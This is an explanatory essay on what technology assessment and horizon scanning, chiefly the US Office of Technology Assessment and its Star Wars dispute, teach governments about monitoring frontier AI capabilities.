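# Lessons from technology assessment and horizon scanning for monitoring frontier AI

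## What technology assessment, horizon scanning and AI monitoring are

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises, carried out for decision-makers. Horizon scanning is a repeated, organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments and legislatures have run offices for this work since the 1970s. Capability monitoring is newer and means repeatedly measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, so that officials notice changes as they happen. Much of the current interest concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those their developers have not yet released.

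The activities overlap. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed in 1995. The Act said the office's basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying technology. Looking for early indications is horizon scanning, while weighing probable impacts is assessment. The Act also required OTA to name each year the technological areas that needed future analysis, which is scanning too. Congress barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, but a body that monitors AI models has to measure them, either by running tests itself or by getting someone else to run them.

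| | Technology assessment | Horizon scanning | Capability monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What will this technology probably do, and what could policymakers do about it? | What is coming that deserves attention? | What can these systems do now, and what has changed since the last test? |
| Time horizon | From present effects to long-term ones | Beyond the current parliamentary term | The present, over and over |
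| Product | A report, often with policy options | Short entries and briefs on many topics | A series of comparable test results |
| Main user | Legislators and their committees | Officials deciding what to study or prepare for | Officials who may have to act soon |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, began doing technology assessments in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines technology assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect or delayed effects. GAO's audits often end in recommendations, but its technology assessments may instead offer policy options, which are possible courses of action presented with their likely consequences and without endorsement. Members of Congress may use the results to fill gaps in research funding,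 draft legislation or shape a national strategy. GAO acknowledges that the field has no single agreed method, with some assessments relying on experts and others involving the public.

The standard official definition of horizon scanning comes from Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes it as a systematic examination of information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". Scanners look for weak signals, which at first resemble background noise but may later turn out to be part of a pattern. Much of the work is reading, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists academic articles, news, blogs and early research reports as sources, supplemented by interviews and workshops. Scanners using a British government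 template, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), describe the topic, rate its potential impact and its certainty from 1 to 5, and give a time horizon. Because this certainty rating is not a probability, nobody can later score the entry as they could a forecast of a 60 per cent chance.

The case for monitoring AI in particular goes back at least to Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually. They illustrate the difference with face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades audited commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities.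 Both audits measured systems at a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously.

### Chatbots, from scan to measurement

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has both scanned and assessed chatbots. In February 2022 it published a short profile of AI dialogue systems, *Sprich mit mir! Perspektiven für den Einsatz KI-basierter Dialogsysteme* ("Talk to me!"). In it, Peters (2022) observed that such systems were already part of many people's everyday lives. Peters saw uses in business and public services and a chance to include people with impaired sight, but also warned of considerable risks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT nine months later. Whether the profile counts as a hit, meaning a flagged development that later happened, depends on how narrowly one reads it. Peters had picked the right field while it was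 still a specialist subject, but the field was already growing.

Albrecht (2023), *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing*, is a background paper for the Bundestag dated 21 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, which is quick for a technology assessment. It covered how the system worked, where people might apply it and what might follow. TAB's notice, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, mentioned a loss of trust in information, misuse, and existing inequalities and discrimination among the risks. It announced that the Bundestag's committee for education, research and technology assessment would debate ChatGPT with invited experts on 26 April, based on the study. The study's stated aim was to derive questions for policy and public debate. An assessment with policy options would go further. It might compare a duty to label machine-written text with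 a liability rule or with public funding for open models, and set out what each would probably cost and achieve.

TAB does both technology assessment and horizon scanning. Its annual report for 2023 lists short topic profiles under foresight activities and records eight completed assessment projects, with five published reports totalling 1,000 pages.

To keep up with new models, which a profile or background paper cannot do, a monitor gives each new system the same set of tasks under the same conditions and records the scores. Some of the tools for testing language systems existed before ChatGPT. Whittlestone and Clark mention WinoBias and WinoGender, two test sets that researchers had built to detect gender bias. Testers can examine dangerous abilities in a similar way, for instance by checking whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software. They learn little from a single score,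 but a series of scores can show when systems pass a level at which officials had planned to act, provided the test stays hard enough. Once models get nearly everything right, testers need a new test, which makes results harder to compare with those from earlier years. Several governments have set up institutes for this sort of testing since 2023.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for assessing a technology early, even though early judgements are so uncertain, starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society has to know about them and be able to change the technology. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control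 has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested, users have changed their habits, and groups with an interest in the technology resist interference.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind this argument, about time, knowledge and the power of the actors involved. All three can fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of managing environmental and safety hazards, finds that the dilemma is false in its most extreme form. Regulators could understand the harm from a new engine without fully understanding the engine, because the chemistry of its exhaust was familiar. They still acted late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. With nuclear power and civil aviation,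 knowledge was poorer but control was easier, because competent organisations ran the systems, followed standard procedures and could build in several layers of safety.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists as hard cases hazards with newly identified causes, hazards that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. A general-purpose AI model closely fits the last description, and much of the harm it might do depends on who uses it and how. The article also concludes that technology assessment has rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and has often shifted to easier questions or become a procedural exercise. This conclusion is based on a broad reading of experience rather than a count of assessments. It also sets a demanding standard, since an assessment can improve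 a decision without preventing the harm.

Collingridge's remedies, as listed by Genus and Stirling, include keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. He did not propose better prediction as the solution. Monitoring partly resembles this approach because it gives up some of the foresight that scanning and assessment seek, and instead shortens the delay between a change and its discovery. None of these activities provides control. A ministry that learns within a week that a new model has a dangerous ability still needs the legal power and the will to act.

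That delay is the main reason governments want capability monitoring of frontier AI. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without it the gap between what companies and officials knew would grow, politicians would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and industry would fund measurements that suited its own interests. (Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer.) They meant monitoring of systems already on the market, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal technology. By 2026 governments also wanted to know about models before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for vetting advanced models for national security risks before deployment. The Revolving Door Project, a US advocacy group, objected that participation was voluntary and that the order cut the vetting window from a planned 90 days to 30. Written descriptions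 of AI also go out of date quickly, so someone has to check them against every new model. For example, GAO's *AI Agents* (2025), a two-page briefing on systems that carry out tasks on their own, described the agents of September 2025 as limited to specific purposes.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Knowing something early is of little use if nobody acts on it. The most common framework for explaining why decision-makers use some expert advice and ignore the rest comes from environmental research. According to David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, users need to see advice as salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice they are facing at the time, credible if they trust its technical content, and legitimate if they think the process behind it is fair and takes account of their interests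 and values.

The framework's central claim is that advice will probably fail if it falls below a threshold on any one of the three qualities, however strong it is on the other two. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written for the governments that had joined the biodiversity convention. Those governments largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose to answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faced doubts about its legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question why the process included so few of their own scientists.

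Improving one quality often weakens another. If legislators help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the findings. Shielding the experts from politicians protects credibility, but the experts may then write reports on questions nobody asked. Including many more groups can make a process fairer, but it can also make the subject so unclear that the original audience loses interest. An AI monitor has a similar problem, because working closely with AI companies may give it better data but make it look less independent.

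The trade-off can be avoided. In south-western Nebraska, farmers and state officials wanted to know what would happen to their shrinking aquifer if they capped pumping or switched crops. Federal scientists built models to find out and had colleagues review them, and local technicians supplied readings from wells. Two local officials, one from the water district and one from the agricultural extension service, acted as go-betweens and answered to both sides. Cash and colleagues credit this arrangement with getting the models past all the thresholds. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but had no such ties and lacked the information to persuade their voters.

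The comparison is suggestive, but it comes from research on water, climate forecasts, farming and fisheries, and none of the four main cases is a legislature's technology office. Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie, and admit that they have found no formula for balancing the qualities. When advice has failed, an analyst can therefore nearly always find, in hindsight, some quality it lacked. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article published the following year, states the claim more cautiously, in terms of what makes success more likely. The framework is much more useful as a set of questions to ask about an institution than as a way to predict which institutions will last.

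### What different kinds of evidence can show

A case history can establish who decided what, in which order, and what reasons they gave. It can also correct mistakes, such as the belief that Congress repealed the law behind OTA, when in fact it only stopped the funding. A single history cannot show that a different design would have saved the office. The Congressional Research Service (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, records that many people found OTA's reports balanced and authoritative, while critics called them slow and sometimes biased. The existence of both views does not settle which was right.

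Comparing countries can reveal whether the offices that survived had something in common. But there are few such offices, and they differ in their parliaments, party systems and budgets as well as in their design. So a feature may be correlated with durability (keeping funding, mandate and independence when political control changes) without causing it.

Surveys and interviews record what research legislators and their staff say they use. People forget where an idea came from, and those who value research may be more willing to answer questions about it. Even an accurate survey measures only whether research is used, not whether it is correct.

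Checking old forecasts against events tests their accuracy if the forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong. It requires a complete list of what the forecasters flagged, because people remember the hits and forget the false alarms (flagged developments that never happened). Misses (developments that happened without being flagged) are harder to find because no document records them. A warning also looks like a false alarm afterwards if a government heeds it and prevents the harm.

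Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same precise questions and scoring the probabilities they give. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Tournaments can show which people and methods forecast well. But the questions have to resolve within a reasonable time, which favours near, well-defined events over the slow social effects that assessments study. The scores also don't measure whether ministers would have paid attention to the forecasts.

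Existing AI monitoring bodies offer the most direct evidence about access to models, the speed of testing and what testers publish. But these bodies are young. One founded in 2023 has had only three years to show that it can last, whereas OTA operated for more than two decades before Congress closed it.

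## How the US Office of Technology Assessment worked

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

By the early 1960s Congress was voting large sums for space, defence and research programmes that few of its members could evaluate, and it had no equivalent of the president's science advisers. George Miller, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said that committees too often got expert advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money.

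Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds two motives for creating OTA. Emilio Daddario, who led the House subcommittee on science, wanted early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Many of his colleagues cared more about having expertise to match the president's. They had recently argued over a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system, and felt that the administration held most of the technical knowledge. Critics in industry mocked Daddario's idea as "technology arrestment", and an economist told his subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of a technology, even a past one. In response, Daddario talked less about managing technology and more about informing Congress. Kunkle judges that the wish for advice independent of the executive was the main reason Congress created the office.

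The House debate of February 1972 supports that reading. Under the original bill, the president would have appointed four members of the board that ran the office. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven of the eleven votes. The House accepted his amendment, which reserved the board for members of Congress, and then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, and Republicans voted 79 to 76 against. Brooks's amendment also removed the office's subpoena power and its authority to start its own studies, according to a *Business Week* article reprinted in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive that the Office of Technology Assessment's staff compiled as it closed. The final Act restored both powers, and President Nixon signed it on 13 October 1972.

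### The Board, the council and the director

Congress placed OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three members from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The Board appointed the director for a six-year term, and the director sat on it as a nonvoting member. A full term spanned three Congresses, but it gave the director little protection because the Board could end it early. Only one of OTA's four directors, John Gibbons, served a full term.

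The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board could also request one, and so could the director after consulting the Board. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request a full assessment. In practice, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, and several committees often backed the same study.

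The Act also created an advisory council of ten people from outside government and the heads of two other congressional agencies. The council had little influence at first. When its members began to suggest topics at their first joint meeting with the Board, in January 1974, Charles Mosher, the Board's Republican vice-chair, warned them that Congress would rebel if OTA seemed to be making policy. A few weeks later the Board decided to begin OTA's first assessment, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned within about two years. He wrote that OTA was bogged down in trivial studies and had neglected early warning.

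The Board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and the Act obliged federal agencies to give OTA information on request. OTA never used the subpoena, and Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explained why in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. Agencies were sometimes reluctant to share technical data, such as the cost and performance of energy technologies in their research programmes. OTA then turned to its Board. Many Board members also chaired the standing committees responsible for science and technology and could have issued a subpoena in their committee's name, so OTA usually got what it wanted. This depended on having powerful chairs on the Board, as OTA did in the 1980s. Blair's examples concern government data, and an AI monitor seeking information from private companies would need allies with similar power over those companies.

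### One assessment from request to release

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electric Power Wheeling and Dealing* (1989) is a typical full assessment. "Wheeling" means using one utility's transmission lines to carry power between other buyers and sellers. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked OTA whether more competition in the electricity industry was technically feasible, and in particular how more wheeling would affect the grid's reliability.

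Before any formal request, OTA's staff talked to the requesting committee's staff, and the idea for a study often came from OTA itself. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a Senate aide who said OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies. An internal committee then screened each proposal, looking at how interested Congress was in the subject, who had a stake in it and what staff the study would need. The Board's own criteria were whether the issue was or would soon become a national one, whether the technology's effects might be irreversible, and whether OTA could add to existing knowledge. According to Warner, though, the Board met for less than an hour on average and usually approved requests by acclamation, because OTA's staff and the members' aides had already settled any disagreements.

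The electricity study had a core team of a project director and three analysts. OTA's founders had expected contractors to do most of the work, with a small staff to coordinate them. But the contractors' early reports were too technical for congressional staff to absorb easily, so OTA's own staff took over the writing and used contractors for supporting analysis. Ten contractors contributed to the electricity study, including engineering consultancies, two universities and Ohio's utility regulator.

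OTA also convened an advisory panel, which had 21 members by the time of publication. They included executives of large utilities, independent producers who hoped to compete with them, state regulators, equipment makers, a Wall Street analyst, and representatives of the Consumer Federation of America and the National Audubon Society, an environmental group. Such panels usually met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask them to agree. In *Technology Assessment*, Blair (1994) told a conference in Norway that Congress probably would not have asked for a study if a consensus had been possible. According to a note in the electricity report, the panel does not necessarily endorse the report, and OTA takes full responsibility for it. More specialists attended two workshops, one in September 1987 on scenarios for competition and one in February 1988 on the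 technology.

OTA sent draft reports to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as 100. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to write a memo setting out the main ones and its responses. The director and the Board received this memo with the final draft, and the Board's review usually took about two weeks. By voting to release a report, Board members certified that OTA had followed its procedure and considered the relevant interests. They could vote for release even if they disliked the contents. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair thought the member had honoured his duties both to the Board and to his constituents.

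After the vote, OTA sent the report to the committee that had requested it, sent summaries to every member of Congress, and then published it. The electricity report came out in May 1989, 20 months after the first workshop. That month OTA also published a 103-page background paper from the same project (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989). Background papers did not need the Board's approval, and OTA had published a disputed paper on missile defence as a background paper in 1984.

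Committees also consulted the OTA analysts who had written the reports. While Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties could ask them to model how a provision would affect a given state.

### Time, money and staff

Several descriptions of a typical OTA assessment roughly agree. In 1984 Warner wrote that assessments ran to 200 to 300 pages, took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. Reppert's 1988 Associated Press report, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, gave about 18 months and 300 pages or more. In 1994 Blair gave 18 to 24 months and about $500,000 in direct costs, adding that indirect costs were often substantial. OTA's budget suggests the same. In 1988 it had $16.6 million and started 15 to 20 projects a year, which is $0.8 million to $1.1 million per project, although the budget also paid for shorter papers, briefings and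 testimony.

| Fiscal year | Budget (dollars of the time) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $2.0 million | 42 |
| 1978 | Just over $7 million | Capped at 130 |
| 1984 | $14.8 million | Capped at 139 |
| 1988 | $16.6 million | Capped at 143 |
| 1995 | $21.3 million | Capped at 143 |

The staffing figures and the budgets for the first and last years come from the Congressional Research Service. Adjusted for inflation, OTA's budget peaked in 1992, three years before it closed. Staff numbers are hard to compare over time. Official counts jumped to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, perhaps because OTA had begun to include contractors. When it closed, OTA had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. It hired about 40 per cent of the researchers temporarily for particular assessments, which let it change its mix of expertise as topics changed.

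### Options without recommendations

The Act allowed the Board to report a recommendation if a majority of its members agreed. OTA's first assessment made recommendations, Blair told Statecraft, but the office came to see this as a mistake and afterwards offered only policy options.

The office did not make recommendations, partly because supporters of the bill had promised suspicious colleagues in the 1972 debate that it would not make policy. Blair's explanation is that a recommendation would have had to draw on values and information beyond the assessment. Withholding recommendations also had an advantage in debate, because legislators on opposite sides could cite the same report.

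In its electricity study, for example, OTA concluded that the power system could be made to work under any of the arrangements it examined, but did not know whether the benefits of competition would outweigh the costs. It saw no crisis that called for immediate action. If Congress wanted more competition, it could amend three federal laws that discouraged it, or give the federal energy regulator wider authority to order wheeling. Congress could also direct the regulator to evaluate the limited experience so far before any large-scale rule changes.

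Some of OTA's overseers wanted more than this. George Brown, a California Democrat on the Board, said in 1984 that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" rather than a list of options. In 1988 he told the Associated Press that OTA should at least have the chance to say which option was best.

Sclove (2010) raised a deeper objection in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Sclove argued that OTA helped create the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, and so obscured the value judgements in framing and conducting a study. On this view, leaving out the recommendation removes only the most visible judgement, because somebody has already decided which question to ask, which effects to study and which options to list.

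The electricity study shows this. The committee had asked about technical feasibility, and OTA concentrated on reliability and grid operation. In a footnote, the team acknowledged that risk and fairness were critical to whether people would accept competition, but said it had not analysed them because they were not directly related to the technology. Yet the team warned in the main text that large industrial customers might bargain for low rates and leave households with much higher costs. A consumer group might reasonably have put that question first. The team also did not fully analyse a federal programme to use electricity more efficiently, which might have reduced the need for new power stations. This scope favoured supporters of competition, because the main finding weakened their opponents' technical argument and the study left open who would pay.

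Still, OTA disclosed these limits, so a careful reader could see what was missing. The panel also included people likely to object to the omissions. Former OTA staff have rejected the related charge that the office neglected public participation, and nearly 15,000 people took part in some way in a study of offshore energy that began in the mid-1970s. But people can be consulted during a study without getting to choose its question. Sclove's criticism is a convincing objection to calling the reports objective, but a weaker reason to think them useless. Going further into questions of fairness would also have hurt OTA politically. Senator Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who was the Board's vice-chair in 1988, was already complaining that some of OTA's studies had strayed from technology into social policy.

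### The troubles of 1977

The even split on the Board did not keep OTA out of party politics. When Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned in 1977, the *New York Times* columnist William Safire alleged that Senator Edward Kennedy had forced him out. Safire claimed that Kennedy, a Democrat who chaired the Board, meant to install an aide as director and use OTA as an extension of his own staff. But Daddario wrote in his resignation letter, quoted in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, that he had always planned to leave once the first phase of OTA's development was over.

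Safire's source was Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the Board's vice-chair. She resigned within a week of Daddario, after losing three arguments with Kennedy over whether to reappoint a Texas Instruments executive to the advisory council, whether to ask the council to review OTA's work, and whether to do a quick study of the evidence for banning saccharin. A Republican senator then also left the Board, citing a lack of time. In July congressional negotiators cut about $1.6 million from OTA's budget request and ordered the office to reduce its staff.

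Colin Norman, who covered the dispute for *Technology Review*, found that it did not follow party lines exactly. The Democrat Olin Teague had sided with Holt and the other House Republicans when the Board voted on major questions. But Norman also reported that most of the senators on the Board had their own aides working at OTA, so even people who thought Safire's story exaggerated had reason to doubt that the office was independent of the Board.

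In the late 1970s the Board stopped getting involved in choosing project staff and advisory panels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) identifies this distance as the remedy, along with efforts by Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, to stay out of partisan fights. His predecessor, Russell Peterson, had already won control of staff appointments, as David Burnham reported in the *New York Times* in 1984. Blair also credits Peterson with separating OTA's staff from those of Board members. Gibbons kept control of appointments, ended cost overruns and paid more attention to what committees wanted.

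By 1988 the Associated Press was describing OTA as nonpartisan, and Gibbons was claiming support from conservatives and business. The Board had always been evenly split, so its balance alone cannot explain OTA's recovery. A more plausible cause is that members no longer appointed staff, though OTA's management also changed at about the same time.

### The priorities list

Peterson was less successful in changing what OTA studied. A former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, he wanted to return the office to the early-warning role Daddario had first imagined. He gave the Board a "priorities list" of topics for future assessments. Many Board members chaired committees, and they saw that with limited money each long-range study would displace work a committee wanted now. Burnham reported that Peterson also annoyed Congress by tending to ignore requests for help with immediate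 problems. He left after about a year to run the National Audubon Society. Kunkle connects his short tenure with the conflict over OTA's autonomy, though the Audubon job may also explain it.

Gibbons looked for a compromise. OTA began an annual survey of what committees needed, and he asked the advisory council to help anticipate the congressional agenda without giving it the right to start assessments. A Board resolution of September 1979 also let the director spend up to $30,000 exploring an issue without approval. These measures left the committees in charge of the main programme. In 1984 Frank Press, head of the National Academy of Sciences, praised OTA's work but thought it had become too popular with Congress to spend enough time on the more distant future.

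Some foresight survived in OTA's electricity study, which Blair described as partly a foresight exercise. In the 1980s nuclear plants were running far over budget, the country had too few transmission lines, and new ways of generating power were coming. OTA and its Board recognised that the industry was in turmoil, and committees informally urged the office to prepare. Utilities were telling John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and sat on the Board, that the industry would fall apart if Congress deregulated it. OTA concluded that the system could cope if Congress made the change carefully, and the industry later became more competitive.

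Blair managed OTA's energy programme at the time, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. OTA anticipated the debate in Congress but did not discover the trend. By the time the report appeared, six states had formal programmes in which companies bid to supply new power, another 17 were introducing or considering them, and the federal regulator had proposed its own rules. A powerful committee was also ready to request a study of the subject, whereas Peterson's list had offered committees topics they had not asked for, which left less room for those they had requested.

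## Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, soon after Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in four decades. Some explanations trace the decision to a dispute over missile defence in the 1980s, when the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper and OTA refused. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the office, nothing else OTA published was remotely as contentious.

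### Ashton Carter's background paper

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The next year the Department of Defense set up an organisation to run the research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". OTA, expecting Congress to ask about the subject, had already hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, to study whether a defence based in space was plausible. In November 1983, when he was about halfway through, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish the results before a Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984.

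Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on lasers and other beam weapons that would strike a missile while its engines were still burning. The missile then gives off so much heat that an attacker cannot easily imitate it with decoys, and one hit stops every warhead on board, ten in Carter's example. But the weapons would have little time to strike, because Soviet SS-18 missiles burned for about five minutes and the American MX for three. Carter cited studies for the Defense Department showing that engineers could build a missile about the size of the MX that burned out in less than a minute, if they gave up a quarter of its payload. Its engines would stop at 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere still blocks some kinds of beam.

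The Soviet Union could therefore respond to an American shield by changing its missiles, building more of them, adding decoys or attacking the satellites. All of these responses would cost money. Carter reported, for example, that small single-warhead missiles designed to get past such a defence would cost two to three times as much per warhead as the MX.

Carter distinguished a perfect or near-perfect shield for American cities from a partial defence, which some experts thought would still have strategic value. His best-known judgement was that the chance of achieving a near-perfect shield was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation ...". He did not examine weapons that would attack warheads later in their flight.

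OTA issued the study as a background paper, without an advisory panel or a Board vote. It had cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director, John Gibbons, could spend on his own authority. Board members received the paper on Monday 23 April 1984, Pressler released it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Gibbons read long passages from it to the committee. One contractor had done the analysis, but Pressler and many commentators cited it as OTA's verdict, and Gibbons had encouraged them to see it that way by presenting it himself.

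Gibbons had also been warned a month earlier, when the Board met to order a full assessment of missile defence. Senator Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

### The request to withdraw the paper

On 4 June 1984 the deputy secretary of defence, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, which the department said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". A study team in the SDI office, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz had criticised it in detail. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three reviewers of his own: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defence. In telephone interviews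 all three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and he kept it in print.

Warner, whose Heritage Foundation paper appeared that November, dismissed the reviewers as opponents of strategic defence, although he gave evidence only for Townes. He missed the better objection that at least one of the three was not new to the work, since Carter's introduction had thanked Kent for help with the research. Three telephone calls were also a much less thorough check than the dozens of written reviews OTA collected for a full assessment.

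Warner's main charge was that OTA staff had put the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis. His evidence was mostly about people's associations and opinions. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, and the manager of OTA's follow-up study had written a book sceptical of space lasers. These facts justify checking the work carefully, but they do not show that it was wrong. Warner did not describe any of the technical errors himself and referred readers to the three sets of critics.

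Warner was more persuasive about procedure. OTA's own advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the paper and that he should make sure OTA published nothing similarly flawed. Warner proposed that OTA publish nothing without the Board's approval, and that it print an agency's comments whenever it relied on that agency's information. The second rule would have shown every reader the Pentagon's objections without giving the Pentagon a veto.

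The charge about secrets remained unresolved. Carter and OTA's programme manager, Peter Sharfman, both had high security clearances, and the Livermore weapons laboratory had briefed Carter on its X-ray laser. They showed a draft to an Army missile-defence official, who told them on 10 April that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. According to Warner, they never asked the SDI office for clearance and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. Carter wrote in the paper that he could give a fully adequate account without secrets, because the physics was well known and the designs were too vague for classified details to matter.

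Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the Board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. The FBI said it could investigate only if the Board or one of the agencies concerned requested it. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make the request because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public and admit that its own procedures had been lax. Instead, it began drafting a clearance procedure with OTA.

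### The reports of 1985 and 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment's full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), had a 21-member advisory panel. The panel included Carter, but also Seitz, who had signed one of the attacks on Carter's paper, and executives from several defence companies. Warner had counted about four opponents of strategic defence for every sympathiser. The report's aim was to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate.

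It also pointed out that, despite the president's language, the SDI programme did not appear to be trying to protect the whole population against a determined Soviet attack, a point both sides tended to overlook. Officials described a longer process in which researchers would look for defences that cost less than the missiles needed to overcome them, the government would decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them, and the two superpowers would then negotiate missile cuts as they deployed defences. Carter's harshest conclusion was therefore about a goal that many people had understood from Reagan's speech but that the programme itself was not pursuing. The New Atlantis considers the 1985 report more balanced and more equivocal than Carter's, but says it still left Republicans "with a bad taste in their mouths".

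Congress ordered the third study by law and asked specifically whether SDI could survive an attack on its own equipment and whether anyone could write its software. OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987 and spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The Pentagon never cleared the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and the system's ability to survive. OTA published the rest in May 1988 with a summary of the missing conclusions, and complained in the preface that the Pentagon's position "stifles rational public debate".

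By then the SDI office was proposing to deploy its defences in three phases. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) credited researchers with impressive technical achievements and found that the first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000, on optimistic assumptions. It would use satellites carrying small vehicles that destroyed missiles by colliding with them, backed by rockets on the ground. This phase might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads, depending on the attack and on Soviet countermeasures. The Soviet Union could probably threaten the satellites with nuclear-armed rockets by the mid-1990s, though SDI officials believed they could protect them. Beam weapons needed several more years of research before anyone would know whether they were feasible.

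The finding on software got the most attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, a news brief from April 1988, reported OTA's conclusion that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. The software would be difficult to test because engineers find most faults in large programs by using them, and nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack. But according to the same brief, OTA did not rule out a highly effective defence one day, and reported broad agreement among specialists that much of the research was worth doing.

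The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the software finding among the critics' "incorrect assertions". Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, told colleagues in 1988 that OTA was obsessed with proving SDI "both wrongheaded and dangerous". Helms was not reassured by the presence on this last study's panel of O'Dean Judd, a Los Alamos scientist who was the SDI organisation's chief scientist by the time the study was published.

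### What happened to the programme

| Claim | Later events | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1984: beam weapons in space will almost certainly not provide a near-perfect shield | The United States never deployed them | Consistent with the claim, but nobody tried to build the full system |
| 1988: a first phase might be deployable in 1995–2000 and stop at most a modest fraction of warheads | The United States never deployed it | Nothing about how well it would have worked |
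| 1988: beam weapons need years more research, with deployment possible in 2005–2015 if funding rises | None in service by 2015 | Caution about the date was justified |
| 1988: the software might fail catastrophically in its first battle | There was no such system and no such battle | Nothing |

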